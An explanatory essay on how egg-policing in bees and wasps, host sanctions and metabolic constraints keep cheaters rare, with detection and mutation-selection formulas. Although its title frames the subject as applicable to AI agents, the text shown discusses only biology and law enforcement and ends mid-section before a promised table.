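# How policing, sanctions and metabolic constraints keep cheaters rare, and which could work for AI agents

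## What is a cheater, and what does it take to keep cheaters rare?

In evolutionary biology, a cheater is an individual that gains an advantage over others by benefiting from their cooperation while contributing less than they do. Biologists study cheaters among bacteria that share digestive enzymes, in colonies of bees and wasps, and in partnerships between species, such as that between bean plants and the bacteria in their roots. Because cheaters contribute less, they should, all else being equal, leave more offspring than their neighbours and spread until too few cooperators remain to exploit. Biologists try to explain why cheaters instead stay a small minority in many populations.

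In three of the explanations, the cheater loses something by cheating. Members of its own group may penalise it (policing), a partner such as a host plant may cut its rewards (sanctions), or the change that made it a cheater may also deprive it of something it needs (metabolic constraint). AI agents are AI systems that use tools to pursue tasks over many steps with some independence. People who design institutions to oversee them have a similar problem wherever many agents share a resource or a job, and some of the biological solutions may work there too.

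### Sharing sugar

Baker's yeast, for example, prefers simple sugars such as glucose, but it can live on table sugar if it makes invertase, an enzyme that splits table sugar into simple sugars. The splitting happens near the cell wall, and according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* (2013), a cell captures only about 1% of the simple sugar its own enzyme frees. The other 99% drifts away to nearby cells. Invertase is therefore a public good, a product that benefits others as well as its producer, whereas a private good benefits only the cell that makes it. Cells that make invertase are cooperators because they give up some fitness to produce a benefit that others share. The loss is small. *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast* (2011) reports a 0.35% reduction in fitness for cells that researchers forced to make the enzyme.

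Gore and colleagues built yeast strains that make no invertase and grew them together with normal ones. In most of these contests neither type won, and the two settled into a stable mix because producers keep 1% of the sugar for themselves. When producers are rare, there is little free sugar, so even that small share gives them an advantage. Once producers are common, free sugar is plentiful, and non-producers do better because they don't use resources to make invertase. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* (2025) warns that the label "cooperation" had led researchers to expect non-producers to drive producers out, even though the private share gave producers a growth advantage of their own. The warning is fair, and the result also means that a small private return can protect a cooperator without any punisher.

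Whether an individual counts as a cheater depends on its relative fitness, meaning how fast its type multiplies compared with another in the same population. A lazy partner that also does badly for itself will not spread, so it does not threaten cooperation. *Cheaters must prosper* (2015) proposes a similar definition for partnerships between species. The literature contains many reports of poor partners but very little fitness data to show that any of them are cheaters. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024) applies the same standard to spore production in the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. A strain exploits others if it forms proportionally more spores in a mixture than it does alone. It cheats only if it also makes too few spores on its own and the exploitation gives it higher fitness than its partner.

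*The evolution of cheating in viruses* (2021) describes two broad ways cooperation can survive cheaters. Helping may bring the helper a net benefit, for example because partners penalise those who refuse, or the help may go to individuals that carry the same cooperative gene. The second way depends on relatedness (r), which measures how much more likely two individuals are to share a gene than two drawn at random. Hamilton's rule states that selection favours helping when rB > C, where B is the benefit to the recipient and C is the cost to the helper. If an act leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more, selection favours it when r is above one third, as it is for full siblings (r = 0.5) but not for first cousins (r = 0.125).

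Relatedness does much to keep cheaters rare among microbes, because a dividing cell is soon surrounded by its own copies. It can't explain why a plant would help a bacterium, since relatedness between species is zero. Even within families, it isn't always enough. In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers (2008) calculate that relatedness in insect colonies is too low to explain, by itself, how few workers try to reproduce, so something else must reduce the benefit of cheating.

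### Why cheaters keep coming back

Cheaters arise in two ways. The first is mutation, and many different mutations can break a cooperative trait. Geneticists who screened the genome of a social amoeba found 140 genes whose loss turns a cooperator into a cheater, according to WashU's *Do cheaters have an evolutionary advantage?*. If each of those genes failed once in a million copyings, mutation would turn about one new cell in 7,000 into a cheater.

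This supply means that even strong selection leaves a residue. Call the cheaters' share of the population x, the rate at which cooperators' offspring mutate into cheaters m, and the fraction by which cheaters' fitness falls short of cooperators' s. In each generation selection removes a share of about s × x, and mutation adds about m. The share stops changing when the two are equal, which gives

x ≈ m/s.

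With m = 0.0001 and s = 0.1, cheaters settle at about 0.1% of the population. If selection weakens to s = 0.01, the figure rises to about 1%. In both cases, selection removes cheaters about as fast as new ones appear, so they stay rare but never disappear completely.

Cheaters this rare are also hard to detect. *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast* (Bozdag and Greig, 2014) examined 110 wild yeast strains and found that all of them made invertase. This rules out the even mixes seen in the laboratory as the normal state in nature. But it is only weak evidence against a cheater share of 0.1%, because a sample of 110 would contain no cheaters about nine times in ten at that share.

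*Kin Selection* (Van Dyken, Linksvayer and Wade, 2011) models the balance between mutation and selection in social behaviour. In the model, when Hamilton's rule holds and the effects of helping simply add up, cheater lineages are short-lived, because selection eliminates each one, though mutation supplies the next. The cheaters present at any moment still burden the population. This burden, called the cheater load, favours the evolution of policing, but a rise in relatedness reduces it more efficiently than policing does. On this account, the common fear that cheating will bring down a whole society is unwarranted.

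The formula holds only if cheaters do worse than cooperators even when cheaters are very rare. The laboratory yeast doesn't meet this condition. Its non-producers gain while they are scarce, so their share of the population depends on payoffs and hardly at all on the mutation rate. Researchers on the amoeba likewise distinguish a regime of mutation and selection from a stalemate, in which cheating stays common without taking over, and from an arms race, in which cheating and resistance take turns sweeping through the population. Keeping cheaters at the m/s level therefore requires something that makes s positive when cheaters are rare.

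The other source of cheaters is a change of behaviour. An obligate cheater, such as a cell with a broken gene, contributes less than its share no matter who it is with, while a facultative cheater does so only in some circumstances. A worker bee, for example, has working ovaries and can lay her own eggs without any mutation when she gets the chance. Among individuals like her, the number of cheaters depends on how much they gain by cheating rather than on the mutation rate.

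### Who acts, on whom, and when

Enforcement is any action that lowers the payoff of cheating. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, give a more formal account. An individual with n partners experiences a total amount of selfishness

y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₙzₙ,

where z is how selfish each partner is and β how much the individual has to do with that partner. Enforcement is whatever effort brings y down, and there are two ways to do it. Suppose an animal deals equally with four partners, one of them wholly selfish (z = 1) and three not at all (z = 0). Then y is 0.25. If the animal cuts its dealings with the selfish partner from a quarter of the total to a twentieth, y falls to 0.05. If it instead frightens that partner into being half as selfish, y falls to 0.125.

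Researchers classify the same mechanism differently. Ågren and colleagues list the legume plant's treatment of its bacteria alongside partner choice, because both change β, while *Sharing the sandbox* (Bruger and Waters, 2015) treats it as a kind of policing. The mechanisms are easier to compare when their names reflect who acts, on whom, and when.

| Mechanism | Who acts | On whom | When | Example |
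|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | Members of the cheater's own group | The cheater or its offspring | After the attempt | Honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers laid |
| Sanction | A partner, often a host | A partner that performs poorly | During or after the exchange | A legume cuts resources to root nodules that fix no nitrogen |
| Partner choice | A prospective partner | A candidate with a bad record | Before the exchange | A reef fish avoids a cleaner fish that it saw cheat |
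| Metabolic constraint | Nobody | Any cell that loses the cooperative trait | As soon as the trait is gone | A bacterium that stops making a shared enzyme can no longer digest a private food |

One animal can use several of these methods. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger reef fish, and they cheat by biting off mucus or flesh instead. The client fish avoid cleaners they have seen cheat, leave for another cleaner, or chase the offender. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that cleaners take less mucus after a chase. Partner choice depends on information from earlier dealings, but a sanction can work on a stranger if the host can measure what it is getting. Both policing and sanctions can either harm the cheater directly or withhold a benefit from it.

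Unlike policing and sanctions, metabolic constraint has no enforcer. It usually rests on pleiotropy, where one gene or regulator affects two or more traits. In the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, one signalling system switches on both a shared enzyme and the use of a private food, so a cell that loses the system loses both. Ågren and colleagues call such links "self-enforcement", but the term obscures how they differ in practice from enforcement by others. Built-in links work without anyone detecting the cheater, but they don't stop a cheater that stopped making the shared product in some other way.

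### How much detection is enough

Enforcers miss some cheaters and hit some cooperators. Let g be the gain from cheating and L the loss to an individual that the enforcers penalise. They catch a cheater with probability p and wrongly penalise a cooperator with probability q. A cheater can then expect g − pL, and a cooperator, who gains nothing extra and still runs a risk, can expect −qL. Cheating is unprofitable when the first figure is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

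(p − q)L > g.

Suppose cheating adds 20% of an ordinary cooperator's payoff (g = 0.2), a penalty removes 50% (L = 0.5), and enforcers wrongly penalize 5% of cooperators (q = 0.05). To leave cheaters worse off than cooperators, the share of cheaters caught (p) must exceed q by more than 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so enforcers have to catch more than 45% of cheaters. If they become careless and q rises to 0.25, they have to catch more than 65%, because each percentage-point rise in q raises the required detection rate by one point.

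Economists use the same rule for human law. In *Law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) use d for the chance that an inspector looks into a person's conduct, a for the chance that the inspector then clears a guilty party, and c for the chance that the inspector convicts an innocent one. In the notation above, p = d(1 − a) and q = dc, so the gap p − q equals d(1 − a − c). More inspection raises both p and q, while better judgement raises p and lowers q. If a and c add up to 1, as they would if the inspector tossed a coin, no amount of inspection deters anyone. Wrongful penalties also discourage people from taking part in a useful activity at all, an effect the inequality leaves out.

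A heavier penalty can make up for less detection. With L = 1, so that a caught cheater loses everything an ordinary cooperator has, p need only exceed 0.25. Polinsky and Shavell trace this idea to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that a state saves money by raising fines and catching fewer people. The penalty can't be increased once the offender has nothing left to lose. L must also exceed g, because p − q can never be more than 1. Merely confiscating the proceeds will therefore fail to deter cheaters who give up nothing by trying. Confiscation can be enough when the attempt itself requires a sacrifice, as it does for a bee that lays eggs when she could be working.

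Metabolic constraint is the limiting case, in which every cell that loses the regulator incurs the loss L and no cooperator does. Then p = 1 and q = 0, so the condition reduces to L > g.

We can also use the inequality to estimate s, the selection against cheaters in the mutation balance. If payoffs translate directly into offspring, s is roughly (p − q)L − g. With the numbers above and p = 0.65, s is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and at a mutation rate of 0.0001 cheaters settle near 0.1%. At p = 0.47, s drops to 0.01 and the share of cheaters rises to 1%. At p = 0.45, s is zero, so cheaters accumulate instead of settling at a low share. When enforcement is barely adequate, a modest drop in detection can therefore multiply the number of cheaters. All this assumes that someone is willing to enforce the rules, which has downsides of its own.

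### Removing cheaters and deterring them

Enforcement can keep cheaters rare by removing them from the population or by making others unwilling to cheat. In law, Polinsky and Shavell call these incapacitation and deterrence. Taking away a driver's licence incapacitates her if it keeps her off the road, whatever she thinks of the penalty. Deterrence depends on how likely a would-be offender thinks punishment is. A penalty meant to deter must grow as detection becomes less likely, while one meant to incapacitate need only reflect how dangerous the individual is, regardless of the chance of catching them.

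A mutant bacterium that lacks a working gene for cooperating cannot be deterred within its lifetime. It can only be removed, and removal has to continue for as long as mutation produces new cheaters. Individuals that can switch between cheating and cooperating can be deterred. A cleaner fish, for example, behaves better soon after a client has chased it. Over many generations, selection can also favour individuals that never try to cheat, because cheating so seldom benefits them. Biologists call this evolved restraint acquiescence. However, Denison and Muller point out in *Maintaining Cooperation* that one partner may manipulate another into helping today without giving cooperators any more descendants than cheaters. The next generation is then no more cooperative than the last.

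Removal and deterrence both leave few successful cheaters, but individuals keep trying to cheat under removal and hardly try under deterrence. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two by counting attempts rather than successes. Effective deterrence leaves very little to observe, and Ågren and colleagues suspect that biologists underrate enforcement for this reason. The best evidence comes from experiments that force individuals to defect and record what happens to them, or that remove the enforcers and count how many of the remaining individuals begin to cheat.

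## How do bees and wasps stop workers from laying eggs?

A honeybee colony has one queen, who lays almost all the eggs, and tens of thousands of workers, who are her daughters. The workers cannot mate, but they have working ovaries and can still have sons, because in bees, wasps and ants an unfertilised egg becomes a male, with a single set of chromosomes from his mother. A fertilised egg normally becomes a female, with one set from each parent. This system is called haplodiploidy. A worker can cheat by laying an unfertilised egg in an empty cell and leaving her sisters to raise her son. Workers who do this usually do little or no other work for the colony.

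Workers in some species mate more readily than biologists had assumed. *Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism* (2023) reports that 41 of 89 young bumblebee workers mated after researchers kept them alone for five days and then introduced males. None of the 90 that had lived with egg-laying workers mated. But most workers in a colony with a queen can produce only sons.

### Brothers and nephews

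In 1984 the biologist C. K. Starr suggested that workers might do better by stopping each other from reproducing than by raising each other's sons, and in 1988 Francis Ratnieks developed the idea into a genetic model, as Ratnieks and Wenseleers recount. The argument depends on how closely a worker is related to the males she might help to raise.

A randomly chosen gene in a worker is equally likely to have come from her mother or her father. Her brother has no father, so he can share the gene only if it came from their mother, and then he has a ½ chance of inheriting it. Her relatedness to him is therefore ½ × ½ = 0.25.

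A worker is much more closely related to a full sister, who has the same father, than to a half-sister, who has a different one. The father has only one set of chromosomes, so he gives the same set to every daughter. Full sisters therefore share all of their father's genes and, on average, half of the genes they get from their mother, which makes their relatedness ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. Half-sisters can share only the mother's genes, so their relatedness is 0.25. Each female passes half of her genes to a son, so a worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son, 0.375 to a full sister's son and 0.125 to a half-sister's son.

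Now suppose the queen has mated with k males who father equal numbers of daughters. A share 1/k of a worker's sisters are full sisters and the rest are half-sisters, so her average relatedness to other workers' sons is

0.375 × (1/k) + 0.125 × (1 − 1/k) = 0.125 + 0.25/k.

| Effective number of mates (k) | Relatedness to other workers' sons | Relatedness to the queen's sons | Males a worker should prefer to raise |
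|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 | Other workers' sons |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No preference |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | The queen's sons |

Relatedness favors policing when a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons (0.25) than to other workers' sons (0.125 + 0.25/k), which is true when k, the number of males the queen mated with, is greater than 2. At any value of k, a worker is more closely related to her own sons than to either group. Each worker in a honeybee colony would therefore gain most if she laid eggs and nobody else did, and she has a reason to remove her sisters' eggs even if she would like to lay some herself.

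A queen's mates seldom father equal shares of her daughters, so biologists calculate an effective number of mates, k = 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …), where each p is one male's share. If two mates father 80% and 20% of the daughters, k is 1/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5. With two mates, k is at most 2, so two are never enough to take a colony past the threshold.

The queen is related by 0.5 to her sons and by 0.25 to her daughters' sons, so she gains from policing however many mates she has had. But she can patrol only a small nest. Queen policing occurs in species whose colonies contain at most a few hundred workers, while a honeybee colony can have 50,000.

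### What happens to a worker's egg

Ratnieks and Visscher tested the prediction in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989). They chose the honeybee because its queens mate with 10 to 20 males and only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. They moved eggs from queenless colonies, where workers lay freely, into cells of a test comb, put queen-laid eggs in other cells for comparison, and gave the comb to a colony that had a queen.

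*Reproductive conflict in honey bees* (Visscher, 1996) reports that workers in these tests discriminated strongly against worker-laid eggs, and through policing let fewer than 1 in 100 develop. They treated queen-laid and worker-laid larvae alike, so a worker's son is safe from policing once he hatches.

When researchers left the queen's eggs where she had laid them, workers removed only 9.6% of those in the large cells for males and 4.1% of those in worker cells over two days of the three-day egg stage. The queen refilled 85% and 61% of the emptied cells within three days, so the lasting loss was less than 2% in both kinds of cell. The early experiments had made policing look wasteful because workers killed about 50% of queen-laid eggs along with about 98% of worker-laid ones, as *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* notes. However, the experimenters had moved those eggs with forceps,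 mostly into unrelated colonies. In the detection rule (p − q)L > g, p is therefore about 0.98 and q, based on the unmoved eggs, is at most about 0.1, a gap of nearly 0.9.

Workers' sons could be scarce because workers seldom lay or because their eggs seldom survive. To find out which, Visscher used an enzyme that comes in several forms. For the first day after laying, an egg contains only its mother's forms of the enzyme. He chose four colonies in which the queen had only an uncommon form, while most workers had also inherited a different form from their fathers. Any egg with that second form had to be a worker's. He put empty male-sized comb into the colonies and collected the eggs after 2 hours by day or 16 hours overnight. Of about 1,950 eggs, 12 could not have been the queen's. After correcting for workers that had only the queen's form, he estimated that workers had laid 2.75% of the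 eggs in the 2-hour collections and 0.29% of those in the overnight ones.

Many more had already disappeared. In a separate trial with 92 worker-laid eggs, the bees removed about 2.6% of the remaining eggs each minute, so half were gone after 27 minutes. If workers lay at a steady rate over a period of T minutes and their nestmates remove eggs at rate r, the share still present at the end is

(1 − e^(−rT))/(rT).

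For two hours, that share is about 0.31, so workers laid about 9% of male eggs (2.75% divided by 0.31). The overnight collections give 7%, which is also close to the best fit for all the data. These figures are rough because they rest on 12 eggs, seven from one colony, and Visscher found the data compatible with anything from about 4% to 14%. But even 4% is 40 times the workers' share of adult males. He also estimated that only about one worker in 10,000 lays, or three or four bees in a colony the size of his.

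*Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris* (Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks, 2005) recorded eggs being both laid and removed, which none of these honeybee studies did. The researchers placed small infrared cameras under eight nests and followed 237 worker-laid and 222 queen-laid eggs. Within 16 hours, the wasps had eaten 91% of the workers' eggs and 4% of the queen's. Half of the workers' eggs were gone within 40 minutes. A wasp eating an egg kept her head deep in the cell for about 40 seconds, whereas a routine inspection took about three. On average across colonies, the queen did about half of the policing and workers did the rest. They also attacked workers as they laid, and stopped 62 of 299 attempts before an egg appeared.

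The tree wasp figures agree with genetic evidence. Workers laid about half of the male eggs in these nests. If 9% of their eggs survive and 96% of the queen's do, workers' sons should make up about 9% of the adult males. An earlier genetic survey of the species found 10%.

### How workers recognise the eggs

Workers seem to identify eggs by smell. In 1995 Ratnieks presented evidence that honeybee queens mark their eggs with a pheromone, but chemists have had trouble finding it. Much of the work has focused on esters from the Dufour's gland, an abdominal gland whose output differs between queens and ordinary workers. Waxy hydrocarbons on the surface of bees and eggs are another possibility. Châline (*Reproductive conflict in the honey bee*, 2004) tested which hydrocarbons bees can learn to tell apart and concluded that alkenes, which have a double bond, were the most likely recognition cues.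 In 2008 Ratnieks and Wenseleers still listed the recognition mechanism as an open question.

Whatever cue workers use, they apply it less strictly to older eggs. In the tree wasp, nestmates removed 58% of worker-laid eggs in the first two hours, 16% of the survivors in the next two and 4% in the two after that. The difference in smell may fade, or the eggs that survive the first hours may have smelled more like a queen's from the start. Honeybees must also become less strict, because a few workers' sons do grow up, and at Visscher's initial rate of removal almost no worker-laid egg would last the three days to hatching.

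Workers also consider where an egg is. Châline found that honeybees removed fewer eggs from worker cells, where workers do not normally lay. Removing fewer eggs there saves some of the queen's daughters and is unlikely to spare a worker's son.

*Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* (2024) suggests that workers of this carpenter ant follow a general rule of destroying any egg that does not match the colony's familiar smell. They eat other workers' eggs, although workers are very unlikely to lay any while a fertile queen is present and took about 60 days to start even in queenless groups. If honeybees follow the same rule, that could help explain why they destroyed half of the queen-laid eggs that experimenters brought in from other colonies. It would not explain why they destroyed nearly all of the worker-laid ones, or why tree wasps ate eggs that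 their own nestmates had just laid.

### Comparing species

If relatedness drives policing, workers' sons should be rare in species whose queens mate with many males and common in the others. Biologists disagreed for some years about whether this pattern exists. In 2004, Hammond and Keller analysed 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found no effect of relatedness on whether queens or workers produce the colony's males. A summary published alongside their work, *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), presents colony efficiency as the better explanation.

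Wenseleers and Ratnieks then published a larger data set in 2006, which they later summarised in their joint review. In the 90 species with data on male parentage, workers' sons made up 0.14% of adult males where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to each other's, and 14% where the reverse is true. A comparison of 48 species found that policing by workers was also more common where relatedness favours it. Policing by queens showed the opposite pattern.

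Such a comparison can mislead because related species may share a habit only because they inherited it. All honeybees have queens with many mates and workers who police, but their common ancestor probably had both traits already. Ratnieks, Monnin and Foster (2001) point out in *Inclusive fitness theory* that the contrast between honeybees and their bumblebee and stingless bee relatives therefore counts as one observation, however many species it includes. The 2006 results still held after a correction for shared ancestry, but relatedness left much of the variation between species unexplained.

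Wasps are useful here because the number of mates a queen has varies widely among closely related species with similar lives. The figures below come from *A test of worker policing theory in an advanced eusocial wasp* (Wenseleers, Badcock and colleagues, 2005), which combines earlier work with its own study of the red wasp.

| Wasp | Effective number of mates (k) | Who polices | Workers' sons among adult males |
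|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern yellowjacket | 7.1 | Unknown | 0% |
| Saxon wasp, colonies where the queen had several mates | 2.0 | Queen and workers | 4% |
| Common wasp | 1.9 | Workers | 0% |
| Red wasp | 1.5 | Queen and workers | 11% |
| Tree wasp | 1.2 | Queen and workers | 10% |
| Saxon wasp, colonies where the queen had about one mate | 1.1 | Queen | 48% |
| European hornet | 1.1 | Workers | 0% |

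The saxon wasp allows the cleanest comparison because its colonies differ in little besides the number of fathers. Researchers observed four colonies. In the three where the queen had several mates, workers' sons made up a much smaller share of adults than of eggs. In the colony with a single father, the two shares were equal. Ratnieks's argument predicts this pattern if workers can somehow sense how mixed their colony is, but the researchers observed only one colony with a single father.

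The red wasp belongs to a group in which most queens have several mates and few or no males are workers' sons, but red wasp queens average only 1.5 effective mates. Genetic data from 342 males in 13 nests showed that 11% were workers' sons. Workers also policed less than in the common wasp, though the researchers could film only two colonies.

Other species fit the theory badly. At k = 1.9, a common wasp worker is related by about 0.257 to her nestmates' sons and by 0.25 to the queen's, so relatedness gives her almost no reason to prefer either. Yet when Foster and Ratnieks repeated the honeybee egg test on this species, only 4 of 120 worker-laid eggs remained after an hour, compared with 106 of 120 queen-laid eggs. The European hornet is even further from the threshold of two mates, and its workers left 1 of 79 worker-laid eggs and 46 of 72 queen-laid eggs after 16 hours. The broad trend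 across species supports Ratnieks, but policing does not begin at that threshold.

*Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* (2020) describes an apparent exception in the other direction, an Australian desert ant whose queens average 2.8 effective mates. In one colony, whose queen had 3.5 effective mates, workers were the mothers of 12 of the 18 males. The nest has many small chambers with a few ants in each, so workers may lay eggs where other ants don't find them. This result comes from a single colony, so another possible explanation is that the queen was failing.

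### Other reasons to eat eggs

Pirk and colleagues proposed that honeybees remove workers' eggs because many of them would never hatch, which would make policing a form of hygiene. Ratnieks and Wenseleers regard this hypothesis as disproved. When researchers killed queen-laid eggs and put them into colonies, the bees did not remove them, so honeybees are not checking whether an egg is alive. Many worker-laid eggs must also be viable, because queenless colonies typically raise a large batch of workers' sons before they die out.

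Colony efficiency is a more serious rival. Suppose that for each worker-laid egg destroyed, the colony raises one queen's son in its place and also gains enough labour or food to raise a further e brothers. Policing then pays when 0.25(1 + e) exceeds 0.125 + 0.25/k, which rearranges to

k > 2/(1 + 2e).

When e = 0, this gives the original threshold of two mates. When e is above 0.5, selection favors policing even if the queen mated only once. For the hornet, with k at 1.1, an e of about 0.4 would be enough. Ratnieks noted from the start that losses of this kind would lower the threshold, so both explanations can apply. But hardly anyone has measured e, and without measurements it is possible to choose a value that fits almost any species.

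Cape honeybees, a South African subspecies, help to separate the explanations for policing. Their workers' unfertilised eggs develop into females who are nearly genetic copies of their mothers. A worker is therefore about as closely related to a sister's daughter as to the sister herself or, on average, to the queen's next daughter. Relatedness gives the worker no reason to prefer either egg, so the policing that Ratnieks and colleagues report in these bees points to efficiency as the explanation.

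*Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* (2010) found that workers of one carpenter ant species ignored worker-laid eggs in young, small colonies but ate them in large ones. Relatedness cannot explain the change, because it stays the same as the colony grows. Efficiency cannot easily explain it either, because a small colony has the most to lose from an idle worker. However, workers in small colonies do not appear to reproduce, so there would be little need for policing.

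Sex ratio could explain policing where the relatedness argument fails, in colonies whose queen mated once. A worker in such a colony is related by 0.75 to her sisters but only 0.25 to her brothers, so she gains when the colony raises more females and fewer males. Wasp workers lay only male eggs, so nestmates that eat these eggs reduce the number of males before the colony has spent food on them. Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks suggest this as one possible reason for policing in the tree wasp, but they did not test it.

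Workers may also police for selfish reasons. In five filmed cases, the worker who attacked a laying nestmate had just laid an egg herself. Empty cells are scarce, and a wasp who removes another's egg makes room for her own. Such self-interest may also explain policing in bumblebees, and it would favour policing no matter how many males the queen had mated with.

These explanations may not matter equally in every species. Relatedness best explains policing in the honeybee, where k is far above 2, and the difference between saxon wasp colonies. In hornets and tree wasps, some other benefit must be the main reason for policing, but biologists do not yet know which.

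### Eggs that escape

Workers under effective policing have a strong incentive to evade it. In rare honeybee lineages called anarchistic, workers lay eggs even when the colony has a queen, and many of the eggs survive. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* (2020) describes how they may do it. Their eggs have high levels of the esters typical of a queen's eggs, and their head glands produce more of a queen pheromone. Other bees therefore seem to mistake the eggs for a queen's and the workers that lay them for queens.

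Châline examined an anarchistic colony that had arisen naturally in Britain. About half of its patrilines (groups of workers with the same father) had produced males. The workers as a whole lost inclusive fitness, meaning they passed on fewer copies of their genes, counting copies passed on through relatives. If ten fathers each sired an equal share of the workers, replacing a brother with the average nephew would lower a worker's relatedness to the male she raises from 0.25 to 0.15. The workers who laid could gain, but most of the colony was raising males that it would have done better to remove.

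This kind of forgery may be harder for common wasp workers. The same hormone controls a worker's fertility and the chemical signals on her eggs. Those signals also appear on her body, so a worker who makes her eggs smell like a queen's may reveal to nestmates that she is laying. However, selection could in principle separate the two traits.

Other workers lay eggs where there is no policing. When a honeybee colony loses its queen and cannot raise another, its workers usually stop policing and raise a last batch of males. Workers of two Asian honeybees, *Apis florea* and *Apis cerana*, exploit this by entering unrelated queenless colonies and laying there. Continued policing would keep these intruders out, but it would also stop the colony from raising its own workers' sons. Châline studied one queenless colony that never stopped policing. Many of its workers developed ovaries and laid eggs,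 but their nestmates raised none of them, and the colony died without producing any males.

Where the queen does much of the policing, workers sometimes kill her. If a wasp colony will die at the end of summer anyway, its workers lose little by killing her late in the season. If she has fewer than two effective mates, they gain by replacing her sons with their own and their sisters'. Ratnieks and colleagues report that, among nests at the reproductive stage, 3% had no queen in two species related to the common wasp, where queens have about two effective mates or more, compared with 50% in six species related to the tree wasp, where queens usually have about one. Old age probably doesn't explain the difference, because colonies last longer in the species with fewer missing queens.

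Cape honeybee workers invade colonies of a neighbouring African subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*, and imitate the secretions of several of the queen's glands. The hosts treat them as queens and spare their eggs, which can accumulate several to a cell. Anarchistic workers have only sons, who cannot lay eggs, but Cape workers have daughters who inherit their ability to pass as queens. A single intruder can therefore found a line of parasites inside the colony.

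## Does policing make workers give up trying to reproduce?

Egg-eating explains why few workers' sons grow up, but few honeybee workers try to have sons in the first place. Ratnieks dissected 10,634 workers from colonies with a queen and found active ovaries in only 0.07% of them. One possible reason is acquiescence, which means that workers can evolve to hold back from reproducing when enforcement is effective. A worker who lays eggs does less for the colony, so her relatives are worse off even if none of her eggs survive.

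*When Resistance Is Useless* (Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks, 2004) introduced the term "reproductive acquiescence" and modelled how effective policing must be before workers evolve to stop laying eggs.

### What a laying worker gains and loses

The model describes a colony of n workers. The queen lays q male eggs for each one a laying worker lays, and S is the chance that a worker's egg survives, relative to that of a queen's egg. Policing effectiveness is P = 1 − S. R is a worker's relatedness to her sisters, some of whom will be the colony's new queens.

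Suppose that no worker lays, and then one begins. Her surviving sons replace a fraction S/q of the queen's sons. She is related by 0.5 to her own sons and by 0.25 to the queen's, so she gains 0.25 × S/q. But she also stops working, which lowers the colony's output of males and new queens by 1/n. That costs her (0.25 + R)/n. Laying is unprofitable when the cost exceeds the gain, which rearranges to

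S < q(1 + 4R)/n.

For the European hornet, the paper uses n = 400, q = 2.5 and R = 0.67. With these values, every worker should refrain from laying only if worker-laid eggs survive less than 2.3% as often as the queen's, which means policing must be at least 97.7% effective. For the honeybee, with n = 35,000, q = 25 and R = 0.3, the threshold rises to about 99.8%, because one worker makes little difference to a colony of 35,000.

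When policing falls short of the threshold, laying spreads until the layers compete mainly with each other and the colony loses much of its workforce. It stops at an evolutionarily stable share, X*, where a worker can gain nothing by being slightly more or less likely to lay. If the colony's output falls in proportion to the share of workers who lay, then

X* = [−B + √(B² − 4AC)] / 2A,

where

A = 2n²S²(1 + R)

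B = 2S[q(1 + n − R + 4nR) − n(n − 1)(1 − R)S]

C = q[q(1 + 4R) − nS].

The formula is much simpler for a very large colony without policing, where workers' sons make up nearly all the males. Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues (2004), in *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies*, show that the stable share is then

X* = (1 − R)/(1 + R).

Here, a worker's own son counts as 1, and a sister or a sister's son counts as R. Laying replaces a nephew with a son, a gain of 1 − R, while working helps to raise both nephews and sisters, a gain of 2R. At the stable point, the ratio of laying to non-laying workers equals the ratio of these gains. This gives 14% layers if the queen mated once, 33% if twice and 54% if ten times.

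The fuller equation shows what happens as policing improves. These are its results for the hornet and honeybee values above.

| Policing effectiveness (P) | Stable share of laying workers, hornet | Stable share of laying workers, honeybee |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 54% |
| 90% | 15% | 53% |
| 95% | 11% | 52% |
| 98% | 0% | 50% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 0% |

Policing deters few workers from laying eggs until it is nearly perfect. At 90% effectiveness, it destroys most worker-laid eggs, but the share of hornet workers expected to lay falls only from 19% to 15%. If half the workers in a large colony lay, their surviving sons can still outnumber the queen's, so each worker still competes mainly with her sisters.

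In the honeybee, the hornet and two other wasps, fewer than 2% of workers have active ovaries. Wenseleers and colleagues compared these figures with the predictions without policing, and rightly concluded that relatedness alone could not explain such low numbers. But in their model, policing does not fully explain the honeybee figure either. Estimates of policing effectiveness in honeybees range from 97.7% to 98.5%, and at those levels the equation predicts that about half of the workers should lay eggs.

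Something else must discourage honeybee workers from laying, or laying must do more harm than the model assumes. One possible deterrent is aggression, since honeybees sometimes attack nestmates with developed ovaries, but nobody knows how much this reduces laying. Both 2004 models leave aggression out and include only egg-eating. They also treat policing as fixed rather than letting it evolve alongside the workers' response.

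### Ten species compared

If policing causes restraint, fewer workers should lay eggs in species that police more effectively. *Enforced altruism* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) tested this prediction in nine wasp species and the honeybee, the only species with all the necessary data.

The researchers estimated policing effectiveness (P) in two ways. First, they compared how often worker-laid and queen-laid eggs survived in removal trials. In 24-hour honeybee trials, 0.67% of the workers' eggs and 45% of the queen's survived, so the relative survival of workers' eggs (S) was about 0.015 and P was about 98.5%. Second, they compared the share of workers' sons among male eggs with their share among adult males. Where both estimates were available, they used the average.

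Biologists dissected workers and counted a worker as laying if she had an egg at least half the size of a mature one. The table gives the results for colonies with and without a queen.

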